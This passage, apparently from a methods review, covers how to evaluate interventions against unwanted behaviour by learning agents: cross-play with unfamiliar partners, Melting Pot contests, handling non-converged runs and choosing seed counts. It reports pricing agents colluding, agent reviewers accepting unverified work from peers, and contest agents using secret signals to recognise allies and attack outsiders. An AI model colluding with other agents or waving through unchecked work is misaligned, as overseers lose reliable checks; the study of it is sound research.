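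Agents can overfit to layouts as well as to partners. Unlike layouts, though, partners adapt to each other during training and can settle on habits that work only between them. These habits also limit what each agent experiences. For example, a robot whose partner always keeps right gets little practice with one that keeps left. An agent can usually observe a new layout from the start, but a new partner may look just like the old one until it acts.

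New partners may make the unwanted behaviour more or less common, depending on whether it requires coordination. Agents that have not trained together will tend to block each other more often, because blocking is a failure to coordinate, but they may collude less, because collusion requires coordination.

### Sellers matched with strangers

Eschenbaum and colleagues tested this in the price game, with 20 possible prices and eight levels of production cost from 1.00 to 1.70. They raised product quality along with cost, so the competitive and monopoly profits stayed the same and only the corresponding prices changed. At each cost level, they trained 250 separate pairs of Q-learning sellers. Training normally ended once neither seller's chosen price had changed for 100,000 periods, which took over two million periods on average. After training, the collusion index averaged between 0.70 and 0.87,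 depending on the cost level.

They then switched off learning and exploration and gave each seller a rival from another pair. The two pairs had trained in identical markets and differed only in their random seeds. Collusion vanished, and on average the sellers played the competitive equilibrium, where the index is zero. This was true both in the first 1,000 periods and after prices had settled again, so the sellers did not just need time to return to high prices.

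In training, the index averaged about 0.80 over the eight cost levels. With a rival whose cost differed from the training partner's, it was 72% lower on average, or about 0.22. The higher values came mainly from the seller with the lower cost, which earned a large profit.

The sellers' policies show why collusion broke down. Each policy assigns a price to all 400 possible pairs of previous prices, so one can trace where play between any two frozen policies leads from every starting point. Eschenbaum and colleagues did this for two pairs of sellers that had settled on the same high price in training. One pair returned to that price from every start, while the other ended up elsewhere from some starts. When they combined one seller from each pair, play could end in several places, but never at that high price.

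Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use the same kind of re-matching, which they call the stranger test, to find out what training produces. They reason that coordination would survive a change of partner if each seller had learned a collusive strategy of its own, and would collapse if the high price depended on that particular pair. A collapse shows that the coordination was specific to the pair, but not that the sellers had no punishment strategies, because two sellers can both have one and still fail to coordinate. For example, if one seller punishes a price cut for one period and the other for three, the first may mistake the second's remaining low prices for a new price cut and start punishing again.

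Eschenbaum and colleagues also let the re-matched sellers keep learning, still without random exploration. Collusion broke down at first, though average profits stayed above the competitive level. By the time prices settled again, collusion had returned to a fairly high level. In the markets with various combinations of costs, the sellers' individual indices then averaged between 0.65 and 0.88. Prices again took a very long time to settle. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the re-matched sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study needed tens of thousands of further periods, which is short compared with the original training but costs a real firm profit.

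### Credit for an effect that isn't there

An intervention that does nothing can appear to work if the researcher tests only the treated sellers with new partners. Untreated sellers might have an index of 0.80 with their training partners, and treated sellers an index of zero with new ones. The researcher would then report a reduction of 0.80, even though the change of partners caused all of it.

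To avoid this mistake, both arms must be tested with the same new partners. The simplest way is to train a pool of partners separately from both arms and have every treated and untreated agent play with every partner in it. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), a study of cooperation in a kitchen game, similarly tests every method with the same 12 partners, each with its own preferred way of behaving.

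In the price game, both arms would then score about zero, so an evaluator would have to turn learning back on in both and wait until the untreated sellers collude again. If the treated sellers are still charging competitive prices at that point, the difference is due to the intervention.

### Collusion that transfers

Eschenbaum and colleagues next trained sellers that could see only their own last price. Such a policy has 20 possible inputs instead of 400 and cannot contain detailed replies to one particular rival. These sellers reached a high index only at the higher cost levels. Whether it was high or low, the index stayed virtually the same with a new partner, and further learning lowered it.

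The high index is stronger evidence at the higher cost levels because of how the price list was built. At a cost of 1.00, nearly every available price is above the competitive price, so even two sellers that choose prices at random earn more than the competitive profit. At a cost of 1.70, two such sellers earn less than that.

Hiding the rival's price might also prevent collusion, but its apparent effect depends on the partners. In training at low cost levels, the index was high for sellers that saw both prices but not for those that saw only their own, so hiding the rival's price seems to help. At high cost levels with new partners, sellers that saw both prices returned to competitive pricing, while those that saw only their own kept their prices high. An evaluator who tested only under these second conditions would conclude that hiding the rival's price causes collusion.

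These sellers can't punish price cuts they never see, so their high prices are collusion only in the wider sense. The same is true of the sellers in Douglas and colleagues' study that didn't know a rival existed.

It is unclear how far these results apply to real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a literature review, finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Language models also may not show the same breakdown with unfamiliar partners, because they already share habits from their original training and don't need to practise together.

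### A cross-play table for PROVE

Luo and colleagues paired one trained agent with one untrained agent in the peer-verification game. They used the ten held-out task sequences, with the trained agent in either seat and messages too short to carry the logs. The table shows the percentage of verdicts in which a reviewer accepted work without the log.

| | Untrained peer | Trained peer |
|---|---|---|
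| Untrained reviewer | 72.5 | 69.0 |
| Trained reviewer | 8.5 | 5.5 |

Training the reviewer lowers its rate by 64.0 points when its peer is untrained (95% interval 54.5 to 72.0) and by 63.5 points when its peer is trained. Training only the peer changes the reviewer's rate by −3.5 points (interval −13.5 to +5.5). The effect therefore comes almost entirely from the reviewer's own training.

The trained reviewer's rate rose to only 8.5% beside an untrained peer. If trained agents rejected work only because their trained peers had stopped asking for approval, the rate would have risen sharply, perhaps to 50% or 60%. The two diagonal cells, 72.5 and 5.5, could not have ruled out that explanation.

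The results look less favourable when one counts episodes in which both agents accept. Both accepted in 65.0% of episodes with two untrained agents, 8.5% with a mixed pair and 1.0% with two trained agents. In the mixed pairs, the trained agent accepted without the log in 17 of 200 verdicts, and its untrained peer also accepted each time. In the trained pairs, only two of the 11 unsupported acceptances fell in the same episode. An unsupported acceptance by a trained agent seldom leads to collusion when its peer is also trained, because the peer usually rejects. The 1.0% rate therefore holds only if both agents are trained.

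The overlap could be due to timing rather than the untrained peer persuading the trained one to accept. The trained agent never accepted without the log in the first three episodes, and untrained agents accept almost every time late in a game.

An untrained copy of the same model is also a fairly weak test of new partners. PROVE starts training from that model, so each agent's partner was very close to it during the first updates. A model from another vendor might argue for approval in ways the trained agent has never met. These games also don't test whether the trained agent still accepts properly documented work from a new partner.

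### Melting Pot

In larger groups, the result can also depend on how many of the agents had the treatment. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) give the example of a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, their paper, presents a collection of games for testing agents with unfamiliar partners.

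The researcher trains a group of agents, called the focal population, in one of 21 games. The focal agents may practise in the game without limit but never meet the background population, a set of other agents that the designers trained in advance. A test scenario combines the familiar game with these unfamiliar partners, and nobody learns during the test. In resident mode, the focal agents are in the majority, and in visitor mode they are in the minority. If *m* of the players are focal and their returns are R₁, …, R_m, the score is

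(R₁ + … + R_m) / *m*,

averaged over many games. The background agents' returns don't count.

Another mode fills every seat with a copy of the same focal policy. This can reveal a fixed division of labour. For example, two robots work well together if one has learned always to wait at a passage and the other always to go, but two copies of the second robot would block each other.

In Melting Pot's first experiments, Leibo and colleagues tested a common intervention against selfishness on three learning algorithms. They gave the agents the group's average reward during training. In two of the games, two of the treated algorithms scored about as well among themselves as their selfish versions did, but fell closer to random play in the test scenarios. These agents had learned to cooperate with cooperators but not how to respond to defectors, who could exploit them. In Clean Up, where someone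 has to clean a river for berries to grow, only agents with shared rewards did significantly better than random play. There was one training run per algorithm and game, so individual results could be flukes.

The score is also a poor measure of a specific unwanted behaviour. Suppose two focal agents and one background agent share a territory, and each earns 100 points. If the focal agents eliminate the background agent and split its share, they earn 150 each, and the score rises from 100 to 150. An intervention that stops the attacks would bring the score back down to 100. A researcher would have to count the attacks to evaluate that intervention.

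Leibo and colleagues suggest using the background agents' average return as a secondary measure of side effects. In the territory example, that return would fall from 100 to zero. On average, agents with shared rewards left their background partners better off than selfish agents did, which the main score could not show.

### What two contests revealed

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest in 2023 that produced something close to the territory example. Teams submitted agents for four games, and the organisers ranked them by focal return over 51 held-out scenarios. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier baseline. In one recorded game, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory.

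The winning team wrote its policies by hand. At the start of the territory game, its agents turned and fired a beam in a fixed sequence. If a neighbour didn't do the same, they treated it as an outsider and tried to attack it and take its walls. Another leading team used a similar signal. In Clean Up, some focal agents lined up to recognise one another, then started cleaning to get the background agents to join in, and switched to eating. Across the leading teams, high returns for the focal agents often came with poor returns for the background agents.

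Such signals also matter for interventions, because treated agents that recognise each other can behave well together and badly with everyone else. A test that only pairs treated agents with each other would miss this.

The held-out scenarios were also not fully separate from development, because for ten days teams received scores on 12 of the 51 and could adjust their agents in response. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the final scenarios also resembled the public ones too closely. They recommend more varied scenarios, rankings within each game, and several measures of social welfare.

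Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, later estimated the abilities behind the scores. Trivedi and colleagues had labelled each scenario with the cooperative demands it makes, such as reciprocity or following a convention, and the new analysis used seven of them. Its model gives an entry an ability θ for each demand and a base rate ρ for situations without the demand. The expected score is the product of seven factors, θ for each demand that is present and ρ for each that is absent. An entry that is worse at cooperating can therefore have a higher expected score. In a scenario with one demand, an entry with θ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.90 has an expected score of 0.48, while one with θ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.97 has 0.50.

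The real results followed this pattern. Higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The estimates are rough because several demands appear in only a few scenarios and the analysis kept only demands associated with lower scores.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor contest in which 25 teams built agents by writing the program around the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The organisers tested the entries with held-out partners, and the best ones then played each other. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Several participants reported much higher scores during development, but the final scenarios changed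 the time, place and number of players as well as the partners, so the drop can't be attributed to the partners alone.

### Choosing the new partners

The two contests used partners that their designers had chosen. An evaluator who wants to know how an intervention performs on average needs a random sample of partners from a stated population, such as all sellers that a given training method produces. The easiest source is other training runs. Ten runs yield 45 pairs of policies that did not train together, but these are not 45 independent results, because a single odd policy affects nine of them. The evaluator should therefore compute confidence intervals by resampling whole runs instead of pairs.

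But runs of one method may all produce similar partners and leave out rare but important ones. Researchers can include these by building partners of specific types. Melting Pot's designers rewarded background agents for particular events, such as cleaning or attacking, and combined the resulting skills with simple rules. In Clean Up, one agent cleans only while others are cleaning. The designers then ran 10 to 30 games to check that each agent behaved as intended. The contest's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma included partners that always cooperate, partners that always defect, and partners that cooperate until someone has defected on them one, two or three times and then retaliate for good.

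Fixed programs can serve the same purpose in the price game. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso let each trained seller play against nine scripted strategies, including one that always charges the competitive price and one that always charges the monopoly price. Results for each strategy are more useful than an average, which depends on how many of each kind the designer included. An intervention that works with eight strategies but fails with defectors will mostly fail in a market full of defectors.

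An evaluator can also train a partner to provoke the unwanted behaviour. The evaluator freezes the treated agent's policy and rewards the new partner whenever the treated agent misbehaves. Eschenbaum and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such adversaries can exploit policies learned in self-play. In the peer-verification game, this partner could earn a point each time it gets the reviewer to accept work without the log.

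For a fair comparison, the evaluator should train a separate provoker against each arm with the same amount of computation. If the provoker fails even against untreated agents, which are known to misbehave, the search was too weak to support any conclusion about the treated ones. The provoker's success rate against treated agents doesn't predict how often they will misbehave with ordinary partners.

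The provoker's reward must also depend on what the treated agent does. A provoker rewarded for every blocked passage could park in the doorway itself, and no intervention on the treated robot would prevent that. A better reward is based on how often the treated robot blocks the way when it has room to step aside.

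## What should be done with training runs that do not converge?

Altmann and colleagues trained learners from ten random seeds on each of their two grids, then left five of the 20 runs out of the results because training had not converged. An intervention can affect which runs converge, so leaving out the runs that don't can hide a real effect or create a false one, even though nobody would deploy a robot that never learned to find its target.

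### Three meanings of convergence

With several learners, "converged" can mean that the agents' actions no longer change, that their average reward has levelled off, or that no agent could earn more by changing only its own policy. A single Q-learner in an unchanging environment is guaranteed to approach the best policy if the learning rates and exploration meet certain conditions. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) explains that this guarantee fails when several agents learn together, because each agent's environment changes as the others adapt.

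A small game shows how much the three meanings can differ. Two robots choose between a left and a right aisle. Robot A restocks shelves behind robot B and earns 1 point if both choose the same aisle. Robot B earns 1 point if it has an aisle to itself. In every round, each robot picks the aisle that would have earned it a point against the other's last choice.

| Round | Robot A | Robot B | Who earns the point |
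|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | A |
| 2 | left | right | B |
| 3 | right | right | A |
| 4 | right | left | B |
| 5 | left | left | A |

Round 5 repeats round 1, so the robots repeat this cycle forever. More training wouldn't help, because whatever the two have chosen, one of them would earn more by switching. Yet each robot averages exactly 0.5 points per round over every full cycle, so a researcher who looks only at average reward would conclude that learning had converged almost immediately. The robots also aren't playing optimally. Robot B always moves to the aisle that A did not use last, so A could earn a point every round by switching aisles each time.

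An intervention may work by replacing a stable bad outcome with a cycle. Suppose all ten untreated runs of a price game settle at a collusion index of 0.80. With the intervention, six runs still settle at 0.80, but in the other four the sellers repeatedly undercut each other and then raise prices again, with an average index of 0.20. If the researcher analyses only the settled runs, the index is 0.80 with and without the intervention, so the intervention seems useless. The average over all ten treated runs is 0.56.

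Agents can also converge in the first sense but not in the third, when they stop changing even though they could still do better. Arslan and colleagues let pairs of trained sellers settle, then tested whether a price cut would raise profit. A cut of four steps on the price list would have raised profit at once, without any reaction from the rival, on 80% of the test's starts for sellers that kept their rival but could not see its price, and on 60% for re-paired sellers.

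### The stopping rule in the price game

Pricing studies usually test whether the sellers' policies have stopped changing. Under the rule that Calvano and colleagues introduced, training ends when each seller's best price in every row of its table has stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. If that never happens, training ends after one billion periods. Eschenbaum and colleagues report that over 99% of their runs converged, so how they treated the rest could hardly change their averages. They seem to have kept the runs that did not converge, because the outcomes they list add up to all 250 runs at each cost level.

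The rule requires policies to stop changing but allows prices to vary, since frozen policies can still produce a price cycle. According to Eschenbaum and colleagues' counts, 527 of the 2,000 training runs ended in such a cycle, including 119 of the 250 at the lowest cost level. Requiring constant prices would discard more than a quarter of all runs and nearly half of those at the lowest cost level.

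Policies may also stop changing because the sellers have almost stopped experimenting. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* applies the same rule, and its runs took 2.33 million periods on average to converge. Under its exploration schedule, a seller in a run of that length tries only about 11 random prices in the last 100,000 periods. The rule is therefore a problem for testing interventions that keep sellers exploring. Douglas and colleagues' results suggest that such interventions could prevent some high prices, but the sellers might charge competitive prices on average and still never satisfy the rule. A researcher who dropped unconverged runs would then drop the runs in which the intervention worked.

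*Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) counts a run as converged if its policies have stayed the same for 100,000 periods or if it has reached the cap of one billion periods. Under this definition every run eventually counts as converged, so the convergence rate is uninformative unless the researcher also reports how many runs hit the cap.

Other studies train every run for a fixed time. In *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, Tadigotla (2026) tested how delayed information about a rival's price and limits on repricing affect consumers when costs fall. Tadigotla trained 60 runs in each of 16 conditions for 150,000 periods per run, then froze the policies and let the sellers trade for another 2,000 periods. In 882 of the 960 runs, prices were still changing late in this test.

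Prices were not constant in 882 of Tadigotla's 960 runs, but learning had not necessarily failed in those runs, since frozen policies can cycle. Tadigotla points out that constant prices would not have proved that learning was complete either, because the values in the tables could still have been changing during training. Checking this would have required copies of the tables from several points in training, which the experiment did not save. Saving them is easy and worth doing in any such study. Tadigotla kept all the runs in the analysis. Keeping only those with constant prices would have left 78, or about five per condition.

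### How dropping runs biases a comparison

The harm from excluding failed runs depends on whether the intervention could have affected convergence. In the coin test it could not have, because both arms used the same trained networks, so leaving out the one failed seed removed it from both. The comparison is still fair, but it applies only to policies that converge, not to any policy a new seed might produce. If the failed policy had saved no steps with the intervention, including it would have lowered an average saving of 4 steps to 3.6.

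There is good reason to exclude that policy, since a learner that can't walk to a coin fails even its own specification. But Altmann and colleagues give no rule for exclusion and say only that the seed did not converge properly. They could have placed each learner alone on the five-coin layout and excluded it if it failed to collect every coin within a stated number of steps. This check could not favour either arm because it involves no second agent and no intervention.

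A result for a selected group of runs can still be useful if the group is clearly defined. *StructRL* (Nowak, 2026) links the moves that a single agent has observed into a map. Once the map contains a route to the goal, the method uses it to teach the agent which way to go. In one maze, this raised final success from 0.17 to 1.0 on seven matched runs that had reached the goal. This shows how much the method helps agents that have already found the goal. It doesn't show how much an average run would gain, because some runs may never reach it.

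Dropping runs that do not converge is much more dangerous when the intervention is active during training. Suppose an intervention has no effect on blocking but makes the task harder to learn. With or without it, the agents block each other in 20% of games on half of the seeds and in 60% on the other half. All untreated runs converge, so their average blocking rate is 40%. The treated runs on the 60% seeds fail to converge. If the researcher drops them, the treated average is 20%, and the intervention appears to have halved blocking.

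In this example, dropping both runs of a seed whenever either one fails would remove the error, because the seed determines how often the agents block each other. Dropping pairs would not help if blocking depended on chance events that differ between the arms. Suppose 40% of the runs in each arm end with agents that always block each other, regardless of the seed, and exactly those runs fail to converge in the treated arm. None of the remaining treated runs then contain blocking, but 40% of the untreated runs on the same seeds do.

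The extreme case is choosing which runs to report by their results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reported that it was not uncommon for papers to select their best few runs from a larger number. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Patterson, Neumann and colleagues tried to reproduce published results for a simulated running robot. Their results across all 30 seeds varied noticeably more than the published ones, but the curves came closer to the originals when they kept only the best 5. They selected seeds this way only to investigate the discrepancy, and they call it bad practice.

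If results follow a normal distribution, the mean of the best 5 of 30 runs lies on average about 1.45 standard deviations from the true mean. Applying the same selection to both arms cancels this error only if their spreads are equal. If the standard deviation is 0.20 in the untreated arm and 0.02 in the treated arm, choosing the five runs with the lowest collusion index lowers the untreated average by 0.29 and the treated average by 0.03. The comparison then understates the intervention's effect by 0.26.

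### The four missing runs in the two-room test

Only six of the ten runs converged in the two-room test, where the learners had to practise walking to an auxiliary target during training. The extra target plausibly makes the task harder, so the intervention may have caused some or all of the four failures. But the training algorithm can also fail by itself, as it did once on the coin grid. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how many learners converge in the two rooms without the auxiliary target, which Altmann and colleagues do not report.

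Their figures still allow a calculation of how much the missing runs could matter, although they do not make it themselves. Assume that each seed contributes one test result. The six converged runs took 13 steps on average, and no game can last longer than the 30-step limit. If the other four had all reached that limit, the average would have been

(6 × 13 + 4 × 30) / 10 = 19.8 steps.

Untreated agents already take 30 steps, and an untreated learner that failed to converge could not take more. If the four missing learners had saved no steps, the average saving would fall from 17 steps to 10.2. If they had done as well as the other six, it would stay at 17.

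Even the lower figure favours the intervention, since untreated pairs never get through the passage. But the size of the saving depends on the step limit, and with a limit of 100 the worst case would be 52.2 steps. Counting successful training runs avoids this problem. At least six of the ten runs produced learners that could get through, and without the intervention none did. This is a good result for someone who can train several times and keep a policy that works, but someone who can train only once faces a substantial risk of failure.

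### Keeping every run

The safest default is to analyse every run in the arm to which the researcher assigned it, whether or not it converged. Clinical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis. They count patients who stop taking a drug as part of the drug group, because these patients may differ from those who continue, and the drug itself may be the reason they stopped. The analysis estimates the effect of prescribing the drug, whether or not patients keep taking it. For an intervention on learning agents, it estimates the effect of starting a training run with that intervention.

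Keeping unconverged runs in the analysis is easier with simulated agents than with patients, who may leave a trial before their outcomes are known. An unconverged run normally still produces a policy, which the researcher can freeze and test like any other. Arslan and colleagues trained every run for 8,000 rounds and analysed all forty. They averaged each run's results over its eight checkpoints, so they could not pick the checkpoint with the most favourable result. Their main estimate therefore describes prices over a fixed period of learning, whether or not the sellers had converged.

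Some runs produce no agent that can be tested, for example because the network's weights grew so large that the program can no longer compute an action. Patterson and colleagues warn against removing such a run or repeating it with a new seed. The researcher should first find out what went wrong, since the settings may have been too aggressive, or the agent may have performed so well that it broke the simulator. If the agent performed poorly, they suggest that giving the run a score at the bottom of the scale can be acceptable, but they advise caution. The researcher should choose that score before seeing which arm has more failures.

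*RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to develop learning algorithms, shows both the value and the weakness of such scores. In one of its tasks, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to build up speed by rocking back and forth. Each step costs 1 point. Runs that solve the task score about −130, and runs that fail score exactly −200. All ten runs of the standard algorithm failed. Two of the new algorithm's ten runs failed, and its mean score was −144.9. Excluding failures would have left no runs of the standard algorithm to compare.

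The mean also depends on the score given to failed runs, and therefore on the step limit. Patterson and colleagues consider a limit of 200 steps aggressive for this task and recommend at least 10,000. If the two failed runs still did not reach the goal within 10,000 steps, the mean would fall to about −2,100. The success counts, 0 of 10 and 8 of 10, are easier to interpret, and *RLDISCOVER* reports them too.

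A penalty score is harder to choose when the outcome is an unwanted behaviour. If that behaviour is chasing, a robot that never learned to walk won't do it. Recording zero chases would credit the intervention for ruining the robot, while assigning a high score would record chases that never happened. It is better to count a run as successful only if the agents do their task and avoid the unwanted behaviour. The researcher should also report how many runs converged in each arm, because a fall in convergence is a drawback of the intervention.

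Bounds are useful when outcomes are truly missing, including when a reader has only the published figures. Suppose a share *c* of an arm's runs has known results with a mean rate *m*. Since the missing rates must lie between 0 and 1, the mean for the whole arm lies between

*cm* and *cm* + (1 − *c*).

For example, 8 of 10 treated runs might converge with an average collusion rate of 5%, and 9 of 10 untreated runs with an average of 60%. The average over all 10 runs then lies between 4% and 24% in the treated arm and between 54% and 64% in the untreated arm. The observed reduction is 55 percentage points, but the reduction over all runs could be anywhere from 30 to 60 points. This range doesn't include the uncertainty from having few seeds.

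Training longer can help if the learners just need more time, though it would not settle the robots in the two aisles. The same rule must apply to both arms. If a researcher extends only the treated runs that have not converged, the treated arm gets more training, and that training goes to the runs with disappointing results. Extending every run avoids this but changes what the experiment measures. In Arslan and colleagues' study, for example, the benefit of re-pairing with visible prices shrank with longer training. Reporting results at both durations is therefore more informative than replacing the shorter run with the longer one.

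### Crashes and replacement seeds

Excluding a run is defensible when the cause of the problem is unrelated to the intervention and the agents' behaviour, such as a power cut that destroys a results file. Even then, repeating the run with the same seed, settings and arm is the best remedy, because it restores the planned run.

Many crashes that look accidental result from the intervention or the agents' behaviour. An intervention that gives agents a longer memory can make the program exceed the computer's memory, and agents that block each other can produce such long episodes that a job exceeds its time limit. Before looking at the run's results, the researcher should decide whether the same crash could just as easily have happened in the other arm. Patterson and colleagues compare excluding runs with experiments on rats, where researchers commonly exclude animals that still perform poorly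 after several retries. Biologists can justify this because they have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks, but no similar knowledge exists about random seeds.

A researcher might also replace each failed seed with a new one until ten runs have converged. This has the same effect as dropping the failures, and the extra runs make the biased average look more precise without making it less biased. If 60% of seeds converge, collecting ten converged runs takes about 17 attempts on average. If the paper then reports ten converged runs out of ten, readers can't calculate bounds, because they don't know that about seven other runs failed.

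## How many training runs are needed?

Altmann and colleagues trained ten learners on each grid, Arslan and colleagues compared 20 pairs of runs, and Luo and colleagues apparently trained their full method once. The number needed depends on how much results vary between runs and on the smallest effect that would matter to whoever relies on the result.

### What varies

If another team repeats the coin test from scratch, its networks will start from different random weights and its agents will try different moves while exploring. The layouts will also differ, and each agent will meet a partner from a different training run. If the agents or the environment behave randomly during the test, even the same pair on the same layout can need 16 steps in one game and 20 in the next.

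Most studies measure the combined effect of randomness in the initial weights and exploratory moves, both set by the training seed. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined sources of randomness separately, which helps a programmer who wants to reproduce a run exactly. An evaluator mostly needs the combined effect, because anyone who retrains the agents gets the variation from all the sources together.

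Training runs with the same seed can still differ. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, retrained a language-model agent that operates websites and measured the sources of variation in its success rate on three tasks. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variation. Most of the rest came from which training examples they happened to collect and from differences between runs that the seed did not control. On the hardest task, the choice of examples alone accounted for 48%. Ten runs with new seeds but the same examples would not show the variation due to examples, so a researcher who trains on collected examples should collect new ones for each run.

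### Why more test games can't replace training runs

Suppose a researcher trains one policy with an intervention and one without, then plays 10,000 games with each. Suppose also that the intervention does nothing, but blocking rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The difference between the two policies then has a standard deviation of 15 · √2 ≈ 21 points. Estimating that difference from the games adds a standard error of at most 0.7 points, so a 21-point difference would look highly significant. The games are enough to show that these two policies differ, but not that the intervention caused the difference.

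*Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies with two different rewards, using three seeds for each, and measured how much their behaviour depended on their stated reasoning. With a reward for accuracy, the three runs gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant within its own run, so a researcher who had trained only the second policy would have confidently reported the wrong sign. The average results for the two rewards differed by 0.056, much less than the range of 0.18 among the three accuracy runs.

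The same mistake can make a confidence interval too narrow. Sahu and Pandey trained an agent in five separate runs to click a filter on a copy of a job site, and tested each run at the same 21 moments. The success rates were 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, with a mean of 0.53. Sahu and Pandey pooled all 105 results as if they were independent and got a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.63. A standard interval computed from the five rates runs from 0.05 to 1.02, which covers nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1. They report the large spread between runs next to the narrow interval, so a careful reader can spot the problem.

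### Adding up the variance

Suppose *S* trained policies each play one game on the same *E* layouts, and the researcher averages all the results. The variance of that average is

seed variance / *S* + layout variance / *E* + residual variance / (*S* · *E*).

A policy that does badly everywhere lowers all of its *E* results together, so only more seeds can average this out. A hard layout affects all *S* policies, so only more layouts can average that out. The residual covers everything else, such as luck within a game or a policy that does badly on one layout.

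Take 10 seeds and 20 layouts, and let the standard deviations be 4 steps between seeds, 3 between layouts and 2 for the residual. The variance is

16/10 + 9/20 + 4/200 = 1.6 + 0.45 + 0.02 = 2.07,

and its square root, the standard error, is 1.44 steps. A researcher who treats the 200 results as independent would calculate (16 + 9 + 4)/200 = 0.145 and a standard error of 0.38. If the intervention saved 2 steps on average, the mistaken interval would run from about 1.3 to 2.7 steps. The correct one runs from about −0.8 to 4.8, so the data would be compatible with no saving at all.

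The formula is for claims about new seeds and new layouts. If the 20 layouts are the only ones that matter, the layout term drops out and the standard error is 1.27. A researcher gets the same figure by averaging each policy's results over the layouts and computing the standard error from the ten averages. This method is sound, but its interval doesn't cover new layouts. The PROVE interval covers new layouts but not new training runs. If the policies also play with *K* different partners, the variance also includes partner variance / *K*.

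### When runs fall into groups

A mean and standard deviation describe a set of runs well when most runs lie near the mean. Multi-agent runs often don't cluster this way because a game can have several stable outcomes. Two sellers may settle on high prices or low ones, and once both have adapted, neither has a reason to change its prices. Small chance differences early in training determine which outcome they reach. The tax regimes in Sharma's simulated economy may be another example of multiple stable outcomes.

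If agents always block each other in six of ten runs and never do in the other four, the mean blocking rate is 60%, but no run has a rate close to that. An intervention that lowers the mean to 30% may have halved the number of runs with blocking or halved the blocking rate within each of those runs. Someone who plans to train ten times and keep the best policy would much prefer the first result.

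*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a collection of games that mix cooperation with competition, shows how too few seeds can miss a group of runs. In a game about a platform and its partners, the first seven seeds mostly produced runs from a high-return group. Three more seeds added runs from a lower-return group, which shifted the average. The paper then applied the dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from a single-peaked distribution. The test supported two groups for two of the learning algorithms. It did not support two groups for a third algorithm, whose results looked similar on a plot, and the paper described those results only as variable.

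That restraint is sensible, because ten runs can't establish the shape of a distribution very well. On their hardest task, Sahu and Pandey describe two groups among ten runs, with about 30% of runs in the failing one. Their dip test gave *p* = 0.07, which is suggestive at best. (A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, here if there were only one group.)

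It is easier to calculate how often a researcher would miss such a group. If a share *g* of all runs belongs to it, the chance that *S* runs contain none is

(1 − *g*)^*S*.

If *g* = 30%, the chance that no run falls in the group is 34% with three runs, 8% with seven and 3% with ten. If 10% of runs go wrong, a researcher needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does. Showing that an intervention makes bad runs rarer takes more runs still, and a standard test needs about 62 per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 10%.

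### Calculating a sample size

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., AAAI 2018) shows that five runs per group can be too few for a reliable comparison. Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. The curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a *t*-test, averaged over the course of training, gave *t* = −9.09 and *p* = 0.0016. This was one of 126 possible splits, so it shows that such a difference can occur but not how often. Henderson and colleagues did not recommend a fixed number of runs, but suggested using power analysis to calculate how likely an experiment of a given size is to detect an effect of a given size.

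In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm and got a false alarm, a difference with *p* = 0.031. To measure how often this happens, they repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of a single algorithm. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test gave false alarms about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's *t*-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, came closer to 5%. They therefore prefer Welch's test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

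Their worked example compares two ways of exploring, one that adds noise to the robot's actions and one that adds it to the network's weights. Five pilot runs of each gave mean scores of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. With *n* runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is

√((1,341² + 990²) / *n*),

or 745 for *n* = 5 and 527 for *n* = 10. The observed difference of 1,382 is 1.9 standard errors in the smaller experiment and 2.6 in the larger one. If the true difference is 1,382, five runs per arm would miss it 51% of the time and ten runs 19% of the time. Colas and colleagues then trained ten runs of each and found a difference with *p* = 0.0037.

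These figures are for a one-sided test, which detects an effect in only one direction. An intervention against unwanted behaviour can also make the behaviour worse, so an evaluator should normally use a two-sided test. By the same method, a two-sided test needs about 13 runs per arm to keep the risk of missing the effect below 20%.

A small pilot can make this calculation badly wrong, because five runs often understate the true spread. In one of Colas and colleagues' examples, the study needs 17 runs per arm, but a pilot that underestimates the standard deviation by 40% gives 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and a larger final sample than the calculation requires. Many whole studies have fewer than 20 runs. An evaluator can often take the untreated arm's spread from earlier work on the same game instead, but the treated arm's spread is harder to guess.

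For planning, a rough formula is often good enough. If both arms have standard deviation σ and the smallest effect worth detecting is δ, a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success needs about

*n* = 16 (σ/δ)²

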